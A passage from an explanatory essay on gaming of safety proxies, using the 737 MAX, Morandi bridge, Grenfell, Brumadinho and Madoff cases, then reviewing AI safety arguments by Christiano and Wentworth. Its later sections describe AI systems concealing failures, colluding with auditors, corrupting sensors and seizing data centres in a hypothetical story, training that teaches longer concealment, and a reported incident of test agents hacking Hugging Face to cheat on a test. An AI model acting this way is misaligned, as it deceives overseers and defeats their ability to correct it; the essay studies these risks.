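The FAA quickly understood much of the technical problem. In November it ordered airlines to tell pilots to use an existing emergency procedure, though the order did not name MCAS. An internal analysis the next month estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software was not changed. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, because it expected crews to recognise the fault and respond in time. The training decision had depended on the same assumption. Boeing later admitted that its two technical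 pilots had continued to mislead colleagues and the FAA about what they had known.

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day. The United States did the same on 13 March, after satellite data showed that the two MAX flights that crashed had taken similar paths, and kept it grounded until November 2020. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report. American and French investigators agreed that MCAS contributed but thought the report paid too little attention to the crew.

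The training decision was exposed partly by a surviving message from 2016, in which one of the technical pilots told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The FAA received the message only in October 2019. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

Prosecutors had charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021, but agreed to drop the case if the company paid over $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Most of the money was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for the victims' families. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal that December. The department then made a new agreement without a guilty plea, and in November 2025 the judge granted its request to dismiss the charge. No court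 convicted anyone of the deception, although Boeing had admitted it.

### What a second failure adds

One crash is fairly weak evidence of concealment because sound aircraft crash too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 new aircraft models have a dangerous flaw that their makers have hidden. In the first two years, a flawed model has a 30% chance of a fatal crash and a sound model has a 10% chance. About 15 flawed models and 95 sound ones will have a fatal crash. The chance that a model that has crashed is flawed is therefore 15 ÷ 110, or about 14%, up from 5% before the crash. Bad luck is still a much more likely explanation.

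Now suppose a flawed model that has crashed once has a 40% chance of crashing again soon in the same unusual way, while a sound model has a 1% chance. Of the 110 models, about six flawed ones and one sound one will have a second, similar crash. The chance that such a model is flawed is about 86%. In general:

odds of gaming after a failure = odds before × (chance of the failure if there was gaming ÷ chance of the failure if there was not)

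The first crash multiplies the odds by 3 and the second by 40. Most of the difference comes from the similarity of the two crashes. If the second had also multiplied the odds by 3, the probability would have risen only to about 32%.

A second failure is much weaker evidence of gaming if an innocent cause would also produce several failures at once. Drought can ruin the harvest in neighbouring provinces, so Beijing would have learned little about false reports from hunger in a second dry province, and much more from hunger in a province with normal rainfall.

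Investigators can also learn more from the first failure by studying how it happened. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew that one bad sensor could make the software push the nose down repeatedly, which is far more specific than knowing only that a plane had crashed. And a regulator does not need to be sure before it acts. In the example, a model that has crashed once has about a 6% chance of a second, similar crash. With 150 people on board, that is an average of nine or ten deaths, which may be enough reason to ground a model that is probably sound.

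## What can still be recovered after a collapse

Grounding the 737 MAX protected people who would otherwise have boarded one, but it could not help the 346 people who had already died in the two crashes. Damage is *recoverable* if somebody can put it right after exposure, which depends on who was harmed and in what way.

### Four levels of recovery

Suppose the snapped cable in the lift example kills one passenger and injures another. The town then learns that the same inspector certified 39 other lifts without testing them. Recovery may be possible on some of these levels and not on others:

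1. The victims. The injured passenger may heal, but the dead one is gone.
2. The money. A court can order the inspector or the building's owner to pay compensation, which helps only if they have the money.
3. Similar cases still standing. The other 39 lifts have worn brakes too, but they haven't hurt anyone yet. New brakes would remove the danger completely.
4. The ability to correct course. The town needs someone who can test brakes, a record of which lifts the old inspector passed, money for repairs and the power to close a lift when its owner objects.

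The third level depends on the fourth, since learning about 39 dangerous lifts saves nobody if the town can't inspect or close them.

### The Genoa bridge

The Morandi bridge, which opened in 1967, carried a motorway across a valley in Genoa. Sloping steel stays hung from three concrete pylons and held up the road. The builders had encased the steel in concrete, so inspectors could not easily see whether it was corroding. On 14 August 2018, the stays on one pylon gave way during a rainstorm, and about 200 metres of the bridge fell. The collapse killed 43 people and injured 16 (Holmberg, *Italy*, 2026), and it displaced 566 residents (Law Society of Ireland, *Motorway chief jailed for fatal bridge collapse*, 2026).

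Autostrade per l'Italia ran the bridge under a state concession. Its engineering subsidiary, SPEA, inspected the bridge and graded its defects, and the transport ministry had to supervise both companies. The grades were a proxy for the bridge's condition. A high grade meant a serious defect and could lead to expensive repairs, so both companies had a reason to prefer low grades.

Prosecutors alleged that managers at the two companies did not check the Morandi properly and left serious problems uncorrected to save money, Insurance Journal reported in 2021. Judges in Genoa had said in December 2019 that SPEA had ruled out checks on the bridge, according to the Italian news agency ANSA. Prosecutors also said that Autostrade's senior managers had delayed a project to strengthen the pylon that later failed. According to trial documents cited in TrasportoEuropa's *Convictions at first instance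 over the Ponte Morandi collapse* (2026), major maintenance cost an average of €1.3 million a year under public management and €24,000 under private management. Part of that gap may come from the reinforcement of the other two pylons in the 1990s, a large one-off job.

On 16 July 2026 a court in Genoa convicted 32 of the 57 defendants. The longest sentence, 12 years, went to Giovanni Castellucci, Autostrade's chief executive from 2005 to 2019, who was already serving six years over a 2013 bus crash that killed 40 people on another of the company's viaducts. The court also convicted managers at SPEA and officials at the ministry. It acquitted 24 defendants of the charges connected with the collapse, and the remaining defendant had died, according to Savonanews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026).

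In a short summary, the judges called the collapse "foreseeable and preventable". They found that some defendants at the two companies had failed to do the required monitoring and that some ministry officials had failed to supervise it (AP, *The ex-CEO of Italian highway operator and 31 others convicted*, 2026).

The defence argued that the bridge had a hidden construction defect that ordinary inspections could not have found. Castellucci's lawyers said he had relied on Italy's leading engineers and the court should not look for a scapegoat. A lawyer for the victims replied that a construction defect would not excuse anyone. He said that two of the three identical pylons had shown the same problem by 1993, and that nobody had seriously asked whether the third had it too.

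Somebody had evidently raised the possibility of the Morandi Bridge collapsing by 2013, when opponents of a new motorway dismissed its imminent collapse as a fairy tale. Repetti (2026) quotes their statement in *La giustizia del Ponte Morandi*, which criticises the verdict, but also says that nobody before 2018 had explicitly identified a weakness that could bring the bridge down. The bridge's designer, Riccardo Morandi, had warned in 1979 and 1981 that it was deteriorating faster than expected and needed constant checks.

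The verdict is not final, as Castellucci's lawyers have said they will appeal, and the court has until 12 January 2027 to file its reasons, according to Zazoom's *Processo ponte Morandi il presidente del collegio ottiene proroga per le motivazioni* (2026). Those reasons may settle whether the Morandi itself was a case of gaming. Il Foglio's *Ponte Morandi, nella sentenza di primo grado dodici anni a Castellucci* (2026) reports that the charges included forgery, but the judges' summary, as AP describes it, concerns missing checks. A company that doesn't look for corrosion can keep a bridge's grades low without falsifying anything, which would still be gaming if the low grades depended on not looking.

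### False reports on other viaducts

The clearest allegations of gaming concern structures other than the collapsed bridge. While investigating the collapse, prosecutors tapped employees' phones and heard what they took to be evidence of false safety reports elsewhere on the network. On 13 September 2019 police placed three employees of Autostrade and SPEA under house arrest. Six other people were temporarily banned from holding office (Parodi 2019, *Three Atlantia employees arrested in probe linked to Genoa bridge collapse*). According to ANSA, the case concerned two motorway viaducts: Pecetti, on Liguria's A26, and Paolillo, on the A16 in Puglia.

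The employees had allegedly falsified these reports after the Morandi bridge fell. By October 2019 prosecutors were investigating about 20 people and examining the records of nine bridges (Parodi and Landini, 2019, *Italian prosecutors widen probe over safety of Atlantia-operated bridges*). SPEA staff had allegedly let an exceptionally heavy lorry cross a damaged bridge based on a false report. Autostrade said that all its viaducts were safe and that an outside company had also inspected them.

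A judge later sent 46 people to trial in this separate case, which also covers tunnels and noise barriers. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Motorway investigation, one plea bargain and 46 on trial* reports investigators' allegations that inspectors graded viaducts without entering the hollow beams or using the special platforms needed to see them up close. Inspectors also allegedly checked some tunnels from a car moving at 60 kilometres an hour, without looking at the roof, and never inspected others.

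If the allegations are true, the gaming continued after the collapse killed 43 people, even inside the company that ran the bridge. The collapse brought the alleged gaming to light indirectly, by giving prosecutors a reason to listen to phone calls.

### What inspectors found after Genoa

Autostrade closed a stretch of the A26 in both directions on the evening of 25 November 2019 to check the Pecetti Sud and Fado Nord viaducts (VareseNews, *Verifiche sui viadotti, chiusa la A26 per Genova*, 2019). Genoa's prosecutors had prompted the closure, and both viaducts were part of the inquiry into false reports (FIRSTonline, *Bad weather, isolated Genoa*). The road was due to reopen the next morning with one lane in each direction.

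Five weeks later, nearly two tonnes of concrete fell from the roof of the Bertè tunnel, on the same motorway, and by luck hit no vehicles. According to Motorionline, SPEA suspended two inspectors who had recently checked the tunnel and reported no risk. More than a year after the Morandi bridge fell, people were still discovering some dangers only when something broke.

Closer inspection changed the grades. Matteo Marvogli, Autostrade's technical director for the area from 2019 to 2021, testified that recorded defects became more serious from 2019 and that inspectors had previously missed defects or graded them too leniently. SPEA had owned only three special inspection platforms for all of Italy, whereas in 2019 three were at work in Liguria alone. Spending on maintaining the region's bridges and viaducts rose from €2.3 million in 2018 to €22.3 million in 2020, ANSA (2023) reported from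 the trial.

Other repairs and inspections followed. Extra inspections found some viaducts on the A12 motorway in a critical state, and emergency works began in 2021, according to records of ANAC, Italy's anti-corruption authority. Autostrade secured about 60 kilometres of unsafe noise barriers along its network and planned to replace them for €170 million, the engineering magazine ENR reported. Genoa's council has been inspecting its more than 600 bridges and has had to close some to do so, according to Prima Pagina News.

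None of this shows how many structures would otherwise have fallen. An inspector who has just seen colleagues arrested may give a harmless crack a high grade, so some of the extra spending may have gone on viaducts that were already safe. Marvogli also worked for Autostrade, which had some interest in blaming SPEA for the earlier grades. But the inspections evidently found much real damage that the old reports had left out, and repairing a viaduct is far cheaper than losing one.

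Genoa recovered the road fairly quickly, with a replacement bridge opening in 2020. Autostrade and SPEA paid about €30 million to settle their own liability in the main case, after compensating victims and adopting new compliance procedures. A state lender bought control of Autostrade.

### Cladding after Grenfell

Autostrade knew where its viaducts were, but nobody had a list of the English buildings with dangerous cladding, the outer panels that cover many tower blocks.

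On 14 June 2017 a fire that began in a kitchen spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower in west London and killed 72 people. During a refurbishment completed the year before, contractors had covered the building with panels that had two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Most of the insulation behind the panels could also burn.

Builders and councils could not test a whole tower by burning it, so they relied on fire tests and certificates. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation. Its findings show several ways to game a test.

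Arconic, which made the panels, had test results from 2004 showing that they performed very badly when folded into box-like "cassettes", the form later used at Grenfell. The inquiry found that the company deliberately concealed the danger from 2005 until after the fire. Arconic denies that it misled anyone or sold an unsafe product. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, failed a large-scale test in early 2014. It passed a second test after adding fire-resistant boards to the test wall, but did not mention the boards when it marketed the product. Kingspan, whose insulation covered a small part of the tower, relied for years on a 2005 test of a product it had since changed.

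The government had its own evidence from a test it commissioned in 2001, in which panels with this kind of core burned violently, but it kept the results confidential and did not tighten the rules. The inquiry traced missed opportunities back to a 1991 cladding fire near Liverpool. When the tower burned, Grenfell's panels had been on the building for little more than a year, but the concealment the inquiry described had lasted 12 years and the government had known of the danger for 16.

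After the fire, officials tested samples from other towers and found about 500 high-rise buildings in England with similar aluminium panels. Owners had replaced the panels on most of them by 2024. But the search also turned up other flammable materials, and many more buildings. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, reported these figures in November 2024:

| Residential buildings in England over 11 metres tall | Number or share |
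|---|---|
| Likely to need work on unsafe cladding | 9,000–12,000 |
| In the government's repair programmes by August 2024 | 4,771 |
| Share of those 4,771 with work finished | about a third |
| Share of those 4,771 with work not yet started | about half |

Seven years after the fire, the government had still not identified up to 60% of the buildings it believed were dangerous. It estimated that repairs would cost £16.6 billion and continue until about 2035.

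Exposure also did some harm, as the mass downgrades of mortgage bonds had done. The victims of the gaming included many people whose homes never caught fire. They had bought flats in good faith and could not sell them once lenders realised that the walls might burn. Some paid for wardens to patrol their buildings day and night until the repairs were done.

Money could make up for very little of what the people in the tower lost. In 2023 about 900 bereaved relatives, survivors and residents settled with the companies and public bodies involved for a reported sum of around £150 million. The criminal investigation has been slow. In May 2024 police and prosecutors said they did not expect to decide on charges before the end of 2026.

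### The dam at Brumadinho

The mining company Vale kept wet waste from an iron mine behind a dam at Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. It had stopped adding waste in 2016. The German inspection company TÜV SÜD certified the dam as stable in September 2018, but it collapsed four months later, on 25 January 2019, and killed 270 people. Many were Vale workers eating lunch in a canteen below the dam.

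Engineers judge a dam by its factor of safety:

factor of safety = strength available to hold the dam ÷ strength needed to hold it

A dam with a safety factor below 1 should fail. The margin above 1 allows for errors in the calculation and for conditions that nobody has measured. According to Brazilian prosecutors, TÜV SÜD's engineers had calculated a factor of 1.09 for the most dangerous kind of failure, below the minimum of 1.3 that experts advising Vale had recommended. Prosecutors say the engineers signed the certificate anyway because they feared losing work from Vale. Both companies deny criminal wrongdoing.

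A panel of engineers later concluded that the waste had suddenly lost its strength and begun to flow like a liquid. The panel found no earthquake or explosion that could have triggered this, and the instruments had shown no clear sign of trouble beforehand. Once the dam began to move, people below had almost no time to escape.

This was the second such disaster in just over three years. In November 2015 a dam belonging to Samarco, a company that Vale owned jointly with BHP, failed near Mariana in the same state and killed 19 people. Both dams were *upstream* dams, in which each new section of wall stands partly on the waste already stored behind it. This design is cheap, but the wall can fail if the waste beneath it turns to liquid. Mariana could have been a warning shot, meaning a failure large enough to prompt correction and small enough to recover from. Regulators tightened the written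 rules, but mining companies went on choosing and paying the firms that certified their dams, much as the factories in Gujarat had chosen their pollution auditors.

The response after Brumadinho was much stronger. Brazil banned upstream dams and ordered companies to dismantle the existing ones. In April 2019 the mining regulator halted operations at 56 dams whose owners had not shown the dams were stable. Auditors who now risked prison were evidently less willing to certify dams, although some may have refused to certify sound ones out of caution.

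Dismantling a dam takes years, because disturbing the waste can make the dam collapse. Vale moved people out of the danger zones below several dams and did some of the work with remote-controlled machines. By the end of 2024 it had dismantled 17 of its 30 upstream structures. People living below the others were still at risk, and some of those Vale had moved could not return home.

In 2021 Vale agreed to pay 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, for the wider social and environmental damage. State prosecutors had charged 16 people in January 2020, but the case later moved to the federal courts and had to restart. In March 2024 an appeal court removed Vale's former chief executive from the case. By the end of that year no court had convicted anyone.

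### Madoff's customers

Bernard Madoff's customers lost money, not their lives, so much more could be recovered. Madoff told them he was trading shares, but he kept their deposits in a bank account and paid withdrawals from it. The proxy was their monthly statements, which by late 2008 showed a total of about $65 billion, most of it invented profit.

The financial crisis triggered the collapse of Madoff's fraud. Customers who needed cash asked for about $7 billion, and he had a few hundred million left. He confessed to his sons, and federal agents arrested him on 11 December 2008. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 150 years in prison. He said the fraud began in the early 1990s, but investigators found signs that it was older.

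The SEC's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business between 1992 and the collapse. The best known came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who tried to copy Madoff's returns and concluded that they were impossible. In 2005 he sent the SEC a memo listing about 30 reasons for suspicion. The agency examined Madoff's firm several times but never checked with an outside party that the trades had taken place, a step that would probably have ended the fraud.

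After the arrest, a court-appointed trustee, Irving Picard, had to trace the money, much of which had gone to other customers. Suppose Anna and Ben each deposit $10 million in a fraud like this one. Anna withdraws $16 million, and the operator spends the remaining $4 million. Ben withdraws nothing, and his last statement shows a balance of $30 million. That balance never existed, but $6 million of what Anna withdrew came from Ben's deposit. If the trustee recovers that $6 million and gives it to Ben, Ben gets back 60% of his deposit and Anna still has all of hers.

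Picard followed this principle by counting each customer's loss as deposits minus withdrawals and ignoring the invented profits. An appeal court approved the method in 2011. Customers who had withdrawn more than they deposited were often innocent, and many had already spent the money. In 2014 the courts restricted most claims against them to withdrawals made in the last two years of the fraud.

Much of the recovered money came from the estate of Jeffry Picower, a Florida investor who had withdrawn billions of dollars more from Madoff's firm than he put in. In 2010 the estate agreed to return $7.2 billion, of which $5 billion went to the trustee and the rest to the government. Other money came from funds that had sent clients to Madoff, and from banks, including JPMorgan, where Madoff kept the account.

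By the end of 2024 Picard had recovered nearly $15 billion, about three-quarters of the principal that customers had lost. A separate government fund had paid $4.3 billion to about 40,000 people, many of whom had invested through other funds. It calculated that, counting all sources, its recipients had recovered almost 94% of their losses. But they waited up to 16 years and received nothing for the interest they could have earned elsewhere. Some who were already elderly and living on savings in 2008 may have died before the last payment.

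The recovery went so well because the money still existed and bank records showed who had it. No trustee could have recovered the money that insolvent thrifts lent in the 1980s to build unwanted offices, because the borrowers had spent it on concrete and labour.

Finding similar cases also helps less in finance than in engineering. Inspectors who find a weak viaduct early can have it repaired before any driver is harmed. If they find a second Madoff, they can stop the scheme from taking new deposits, but its existing customers have already lost money. The SEC still had good reason to act on other cases, and in December 2009 it required many investment advisers who control their clients' assets to accept an annual surprise check by an independent accountant.

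### Failures one at a time

One collapse can reveal a flaw in time to save most of a group of similar structures, if they fail one at a time and somebody can still inspect and repair the rest. Suppose 100 bridges share a hidden flaw that gives each a 1% annual chance of falling. If they fail independently, the first will fall after about a year on average. If inspectors then recognise the flaw and repair the other 99 at a steady pace over two years, about one more will fall while they work (an average of 50 unrepaired bridges × 1% × 2 years), and the other 98 will survive. Roughly one more bridge will fall for each year that investigators spend blaming the wrong cause.

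If an earthquake brought all 100 down together, none would be left to repair. The same goes for any group of things that share both a flaw and a trigger, including copies of an AI system.

After one bridge failed in Genoa and one tower at Grenfell, engineers could examine hundreds or thousands of others that were still standing. The English figures also show how slow this work can be when nobody knows where the dangerous buildings are or who should pay. These cases are famous partly because they led to large investigations, so they probably make recovery look more common than it is. The dam at Mariana also failed alone, leaving more than three years to deal with others before the next collapse. Engineers could have drained or strengthened the Brumadinho dam in that time, but Vale had a certificate of stability for it.

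## The argument that AI could postpone or prevent visible failure

Italian engineers re-examined hundreds of viaducts because one bridge had fallen in plain view. Some AI researchers worry that advanced AI could remove this kind of warning. Developers train AI systems to avoid results that people would recognise as failures, and a capable system might do this by keeping people from recognising the failures.

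Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning language models, set out the argument in 2019 and retold it as a story in 2021. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, published a simpler version in 2022. Christiano calls an AI system *aligned* if it is trying to do what people want it to do.

### No agreed point of failure

Trial and error works well when somebody can measure the result quickly. *What Failure Looks Like* (Christiano, 2019) gives the example of persuading Bob to vote for Alice. A campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether the help worked. Machine learning can try far more strategies than a person can, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want.

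Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints and make residents feel safe. At first, the easiest way to do this may be to prevent crime. Christiano suggests that the easiest way would eventually be to hide the force's failures and discourage people from complaining. People would notice some of this and improve the measures. But as the economy grew more complicated, they would need AI for this too, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable.

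He thinks there may never be "any discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Many people's gains in wealth would be real, and well-informed people could honestly disagree about whether life was improving. A country that stopped using the systems would fall behind its rivals. The hidden loss is people's ability to steer their own society. A bankruptcy forces a lender to write down a loan on a particular day, but no comparable event forces anyone to record this loss.

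The same essay makes a separate claim about AI systems that seek influence for its own sake and behave well because good behaviour earns them more of it. Christiano expects a few of these to fail openly. An automated company, for example, might take its investors' money and run. But protection against a much larger failure would be expensive, and people might not pay for it without a clear warning. If people are good at stopping small failures early, he writes, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". The reasoning is that most medium-sized failures start small, so if people always catch them early, the only failures left are those that become large before anybody notices, perhaps because many automated systems fail together.

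### A story in which the alarms keep working

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes step by step how this might happen. In the story, AI systems run factories, choose investments and design other AI systems. People can no longer judge the work itself, so they judge it by results, such as whether their savings grow and whether their cities survive in war games.

The first failures look familiar. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter although it earned no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the city's communications and make everything there look fine.

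All of this comes to light, and people respond sensibly. When they discover a fraud, even long afterwards, they penalize it heavily in training. When somebody corrects an audit, they train on the corrected figures. They also monitor the city by satellite. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that will look suspicious next year.

People then audit the auditors and install so many cameras that nobody could tamper with one unseen. For a time this makes them safer. When drones become able to rob and kidnap people without anyone knowing who sent them, new rules make each attack traceable to an owner, and the danger recedes. But machines now build the sensors and maintain the rules. Some AI auditors always report that all is well. Others, trained to be sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms a human would understand, and people grow numb to the warnings.

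There is still no visible catastrophe, because the systems avoid any that cameras would record, since it would also appear in the forecasts. Finally the sensors fail. Machines seize the data centres, replace the training data with permanently good results so that every report is perfect, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. This would not count as exposure by collapse, because nobody would still be able to trace the failure to its cause.

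Christiano expects alignment to be somewhat easier than in this story, society to be less competent and the outcome to be better, and he does not offer the story as a forecast. He places it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. His doubt about society's competence matters most here, because he thinks a likelier family of stories has AI systems stealing and committing fraud "all over the place" much earlier, while the mechanisms for correcting them break down. Collapses would then come sooner and everyone would see them. The story also assumes that only about three years pass between a slightly strange world and an unrecognisable one. He finds a slower version much less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems.

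### The error dashboard

Wentworth's version of the argument does not require advanced AI. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers soon find that the easiest way to do this is to stop the software from reporting errors.

Suppose customers run into 100 errors a week and the dashboard shows them all. The developers fix 30 and silence 60. The dashboard now shows 10, but customers still run into 70. Customers are better off than before, so the bonus looks like a success even to someone who asks them. The harm comes later, because nobody is looking for the 60 silenced errors and new ones can go unseen too. Engineers usually improve a product by trying a design and fixing what goes wrong, and the bonus has made it harder for them to see what goes wrong.

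Wentworth thinks *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training AI, has the same flaw. People rate an AI system's output, and training makes highly rated output more likely. If the raters tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, training removes the mistakes they notice and leaves or even encourages the ones they miss. This can happen even if the system isn't clever and doesn't want to deceive anyone. Christiano's ending requires machines that can defeat every sensor on Earth, so evidence that today's systems hide mistakes supports Wentworth's point much more than Christiano's.

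Together, these accounts rest on five premises, and each could be false while the others are true:

1. Developers select AI systems by their visible results.
2. Repairs remove the most visible failures first.
3. Penalties for later discovery teach systems to conceal things for longer.
4. People hand the checking over to AI systems too.
5. People can no longer tell real warnings from false ones.

### Selecting systems by visible results

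This premise is hard to deny as a description of current practice, since developers can only train on something they can observe, but how much harm it does is open to question. Tobias Baumann, commenting on Christiano's 2019 essay, pointed out that organisations have always chased what is easy to measure. He thought the difficulty of training AI on anything else might be a limitation of present methods, which a more general intelligence would overcome. Christiano agreed that this difficulty was not inherent to AI, and said he was describing what seemed most likely to go wrong.

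The history of powerful new methods is somewhat reassuring, because people have generally tried them on everything and dropped them where the answers were silly. In the 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient way to find the best solution to a large class of problems, and he later used a computer to plan his own diet. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He ruled out vinegar, and the next plan included 200 stock cubes a day. After a few more attempts he went back to common sense.

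Dantzig was safe because he read the proposed diet before following it and knew that vinegar is not a meal. A competent person who reviews an AI system's proposals provides the same protection. That protection is missing when the system acts by itself, or when it designs a factory so complicated that the reviewer could not spot an equally obvious mistake.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that some gap between a system's intended aim and its actual aim is unavoidable. A developer can't express a human goal perfectly as a formula, and training never satisfies the formula perfectly because the data, the model and the computing time are limited. The gap may do little harm under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation the measured score can keep rising while the real outcome gets worse. They argue that developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose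 systems, because nobody can locate in advance the point where this starts.

The unavoidable gap is well established, but that doesn't mean the turning point is near. The argument also makes the recommended limit hard to set, because a developer who cannot locate the turning point does not know where the limit should be. The best available answer is probably to set it low and raise it slowly, but that would work only if people could see the first signs of trouble.

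### Repairing visible failures first

Wentworth considers the objection that large organisations hide problems all the time, yet humanity is still here. He replies that the public often learns about such problems only after a disaster, and that humanity has survived them because it was hard to kill everyone with twentieth-century technology. The Grenfell and Brumadinho disasters support his first point.

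Hidden problems have stayed survivable partly because technology was limited, but also because organisations fail separately. When Tricolor went bankrupt, its lenders lost money, but other companies went on selling used cars, and its employees could look for work at firms that kept honest accounts. Competitors, courts and voters remove many badly run organisations long before they can threaten everyone else. This protection might survive in an economy run by many different AI systems, but it would be weaker if copies of a few systems ran the economy.

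People have also corrected AI systems that were already in wide use. YouTube once recommended videos largely by how often people clicked on them, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2012 it began to favour videos that people kept watching, and it later added surveys asking viewers whether they were satisfied. This is good evidence that a company can change a popular system when its faults annoy people, but weaker evidence about faults that nobody notices. Each change also replaced one proxy with a better one, as Christiano predicts for the early years of his story.

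The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks patching will be enough for AI alignment, which he compares to aviation safety. Aviation engineers have no grand theory of crashes. They fix one cause at a time, and they also run tests and build in redundancy so they don't have to wait for a crash. Scott Alexander replied in *Nicholas Decker In Hell* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) by imagining Decker as the slave of slow-witted demons. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, until he stops doing either. They then plan to make a million copies of him, each stronger than any demon, and feel confident because he has behaved well for months.

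The demons wrongly treat obedience under threat as evidence of what will happen when the threat is gone. But the story assumes that the slave already wants to be free, and Decker and Alexander disagree partly about whether AI systems will have any such wish. Aviation is also a less reassuring model than Decker suggests, since regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash.

At least one medium-sized warning has already arrived. In July 2026 several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into the AI company Hugging Face, looking for a way to cheat on their test. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, suggested in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that it might be "the clearest warning shot we ever get". But the law professor Peter Salib told Lawfare that OpenAI apparently did not understand what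 its agents were doing until Hugging Face complained. Alexander expects AI companies to fix the precise flaw behind the incident, which was that some test questions were impossible. If they fix nothing deeper, the next failure of this kind may be harder to see.

### Teaching longer concealment

Christiano explained this premise most clearly in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP. Suppose a manager reviews an AI worker every week, and one week the worker gets a good score by faking some numbers, which the manager discovers a week later. The obvious remedy is to judge the worker on whether its results still look good after a month. This works, and if a slower fraud turns up, the manager can lengthen the period again. Each extension deals with every problem seen so far. Any remaining problem takes longer to surface than any the manager has seen, so someone who asks for a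 costly precaution has no past case to point to.

The natural objection is that a worker who expects careful checks may find it easier to do the job honestly. Whether that holds depends on how much the effort of hiding a fake reduces the return it can report, as a made-up example shows. Training can lead an AI investment adviser to any of four strategies, and it favours the one that reports the highest return without being penalised. Honest work earns 8% a year. A crude fake reports 14% but is discovered within a year. A careful fake reports 11% but is discovered within three. An elaborate fake stays hidden for nearly ten years, but it reports only 9% if hiding it takes little effort and 7% if hiding it takes a lot.

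| Training penalises fraud discovered within | Strategy favoured if concealment is cheap | Strategy favoured if concealment is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| No later check | Crude fake | Crude fake |
| 1 year | Careful fake | Careful fake |
| 3 years | Elaborate fake | Honest work |
| 10 years | Honest work | Honest work |

Longer checks eventually produce honest work whether concealment is easy or hard. With the three-year check, however, no fraud comes to light for years afterwards in either case, so the developer cannot tell an honest adviser from an elaborate fake by waiting a little longer. The developer also cannot realistically wait ten years between rounds of training.

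The reformed pollution audits in Gujarat are evidence that checks can produce honesty. But those auditors could easily have taken honest readings all along, and the new rules left them little to gain from false ones. An AI system given an impossible task differs because it cannot earn a good score through honest work.

Donald Hobson, in another comment on the 2019 essay, doubted that AI systems would get enough practice at deception. He imagined that a system learning by trial and error to reduce crime might lengthen the forms for reporting a crime, so that fewer people bother. Officials would quickly notice and stop it. The system would have to fail like this many times before it found a method that nobody noticed, and by then people would know a good deal about how such systems go wrong. This is a strong objection for any system that learns only from its own mistakes. But the systems in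 Christiano's 2021 story have also learned about fraud from data, so they can plan to avoid discovery without getting caught first.

Nobody understands training well enough to say what an AI system learns from a penalty. Alexander compares the system to a child punished for stealing a biscuit. The child may come to fear biscuits, learn to steal more carefully or accept that stealing is wrong. An AI system may learn something like one of these lessons, or a mixture of them.

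### Handing over the checks

If AI systems work much faster than people, people will probably need other AI systems to check them. Carl Shulman thought this would help. Replying to Christiano's 2019 essay, he argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would largely reverse harms such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks. If people had already lost the power to reverse such harms, he thought they would go on to lose nearly all control. He therefore expected one extreme or the other, with little time in between for a slow, unnoticed decline. Rohin Shah similarly expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning.

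Another commenter pointed out that a partly aligned system may aim at the wrong thing when asked to solve alignment, so the plan works best if people can check its solutions. Checking a solution is often far easier than finding one. For example, a computer can check a long mathematical proof line by line, even if finding the proof took years. But it is much harder to check a claim that a new AI system will behave well in circumstances nobody has seen.

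The number of checkers matters less than how different they are. If ten independent auditors each miss a certain fraud half the time, all ten will miss it in only about one case in a thousand, whereas ten copies of the same auditor may all miss it half the time.

Christiano thought it would be difficult for AI systems to corrupt the sensors. He told Shulman that most ways of doing so pass through stages that leave hints, and that a weaker AI could spot the hints and give the behaviour a low score. He thought this defence would eventually fail, but quite late. His story of perfect reports is an attempt to describe how things might fail if people dealt with most of the obvious dangers, but he said the most likely outcome overall was that people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

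### Telling real warnings from false ones

Wentworth imagines a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. The process looks to the lord like a strange ritual with dung and charcoal. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode, and another says that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them. He could follow the recipe himself, but then he would be mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust.

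A sensible lord might still burn a spoonful at a safe distance. Small tests like this can settle many such disputes, so the premise holds best for harms that appear slowly or only on a large scale. Wentworth's other example is leaded petrol, whose effects on whole populations took decades to show. Even then, there was some early warning, as workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning in 1924. The industry and its regulators lacked the will to act more than they lacked evidence of danger.

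False alarms can make that willingness harder to sustain. Suppose AI watchdogs issue 1,000 warnings a year, of which five are real, and investigators have time to examine 50 chosen at random. Even if they judge each one correctly, they have only about a 23% chance of finding at least one real problem. After a year or two with no result, a reasonable official might cut the budget.

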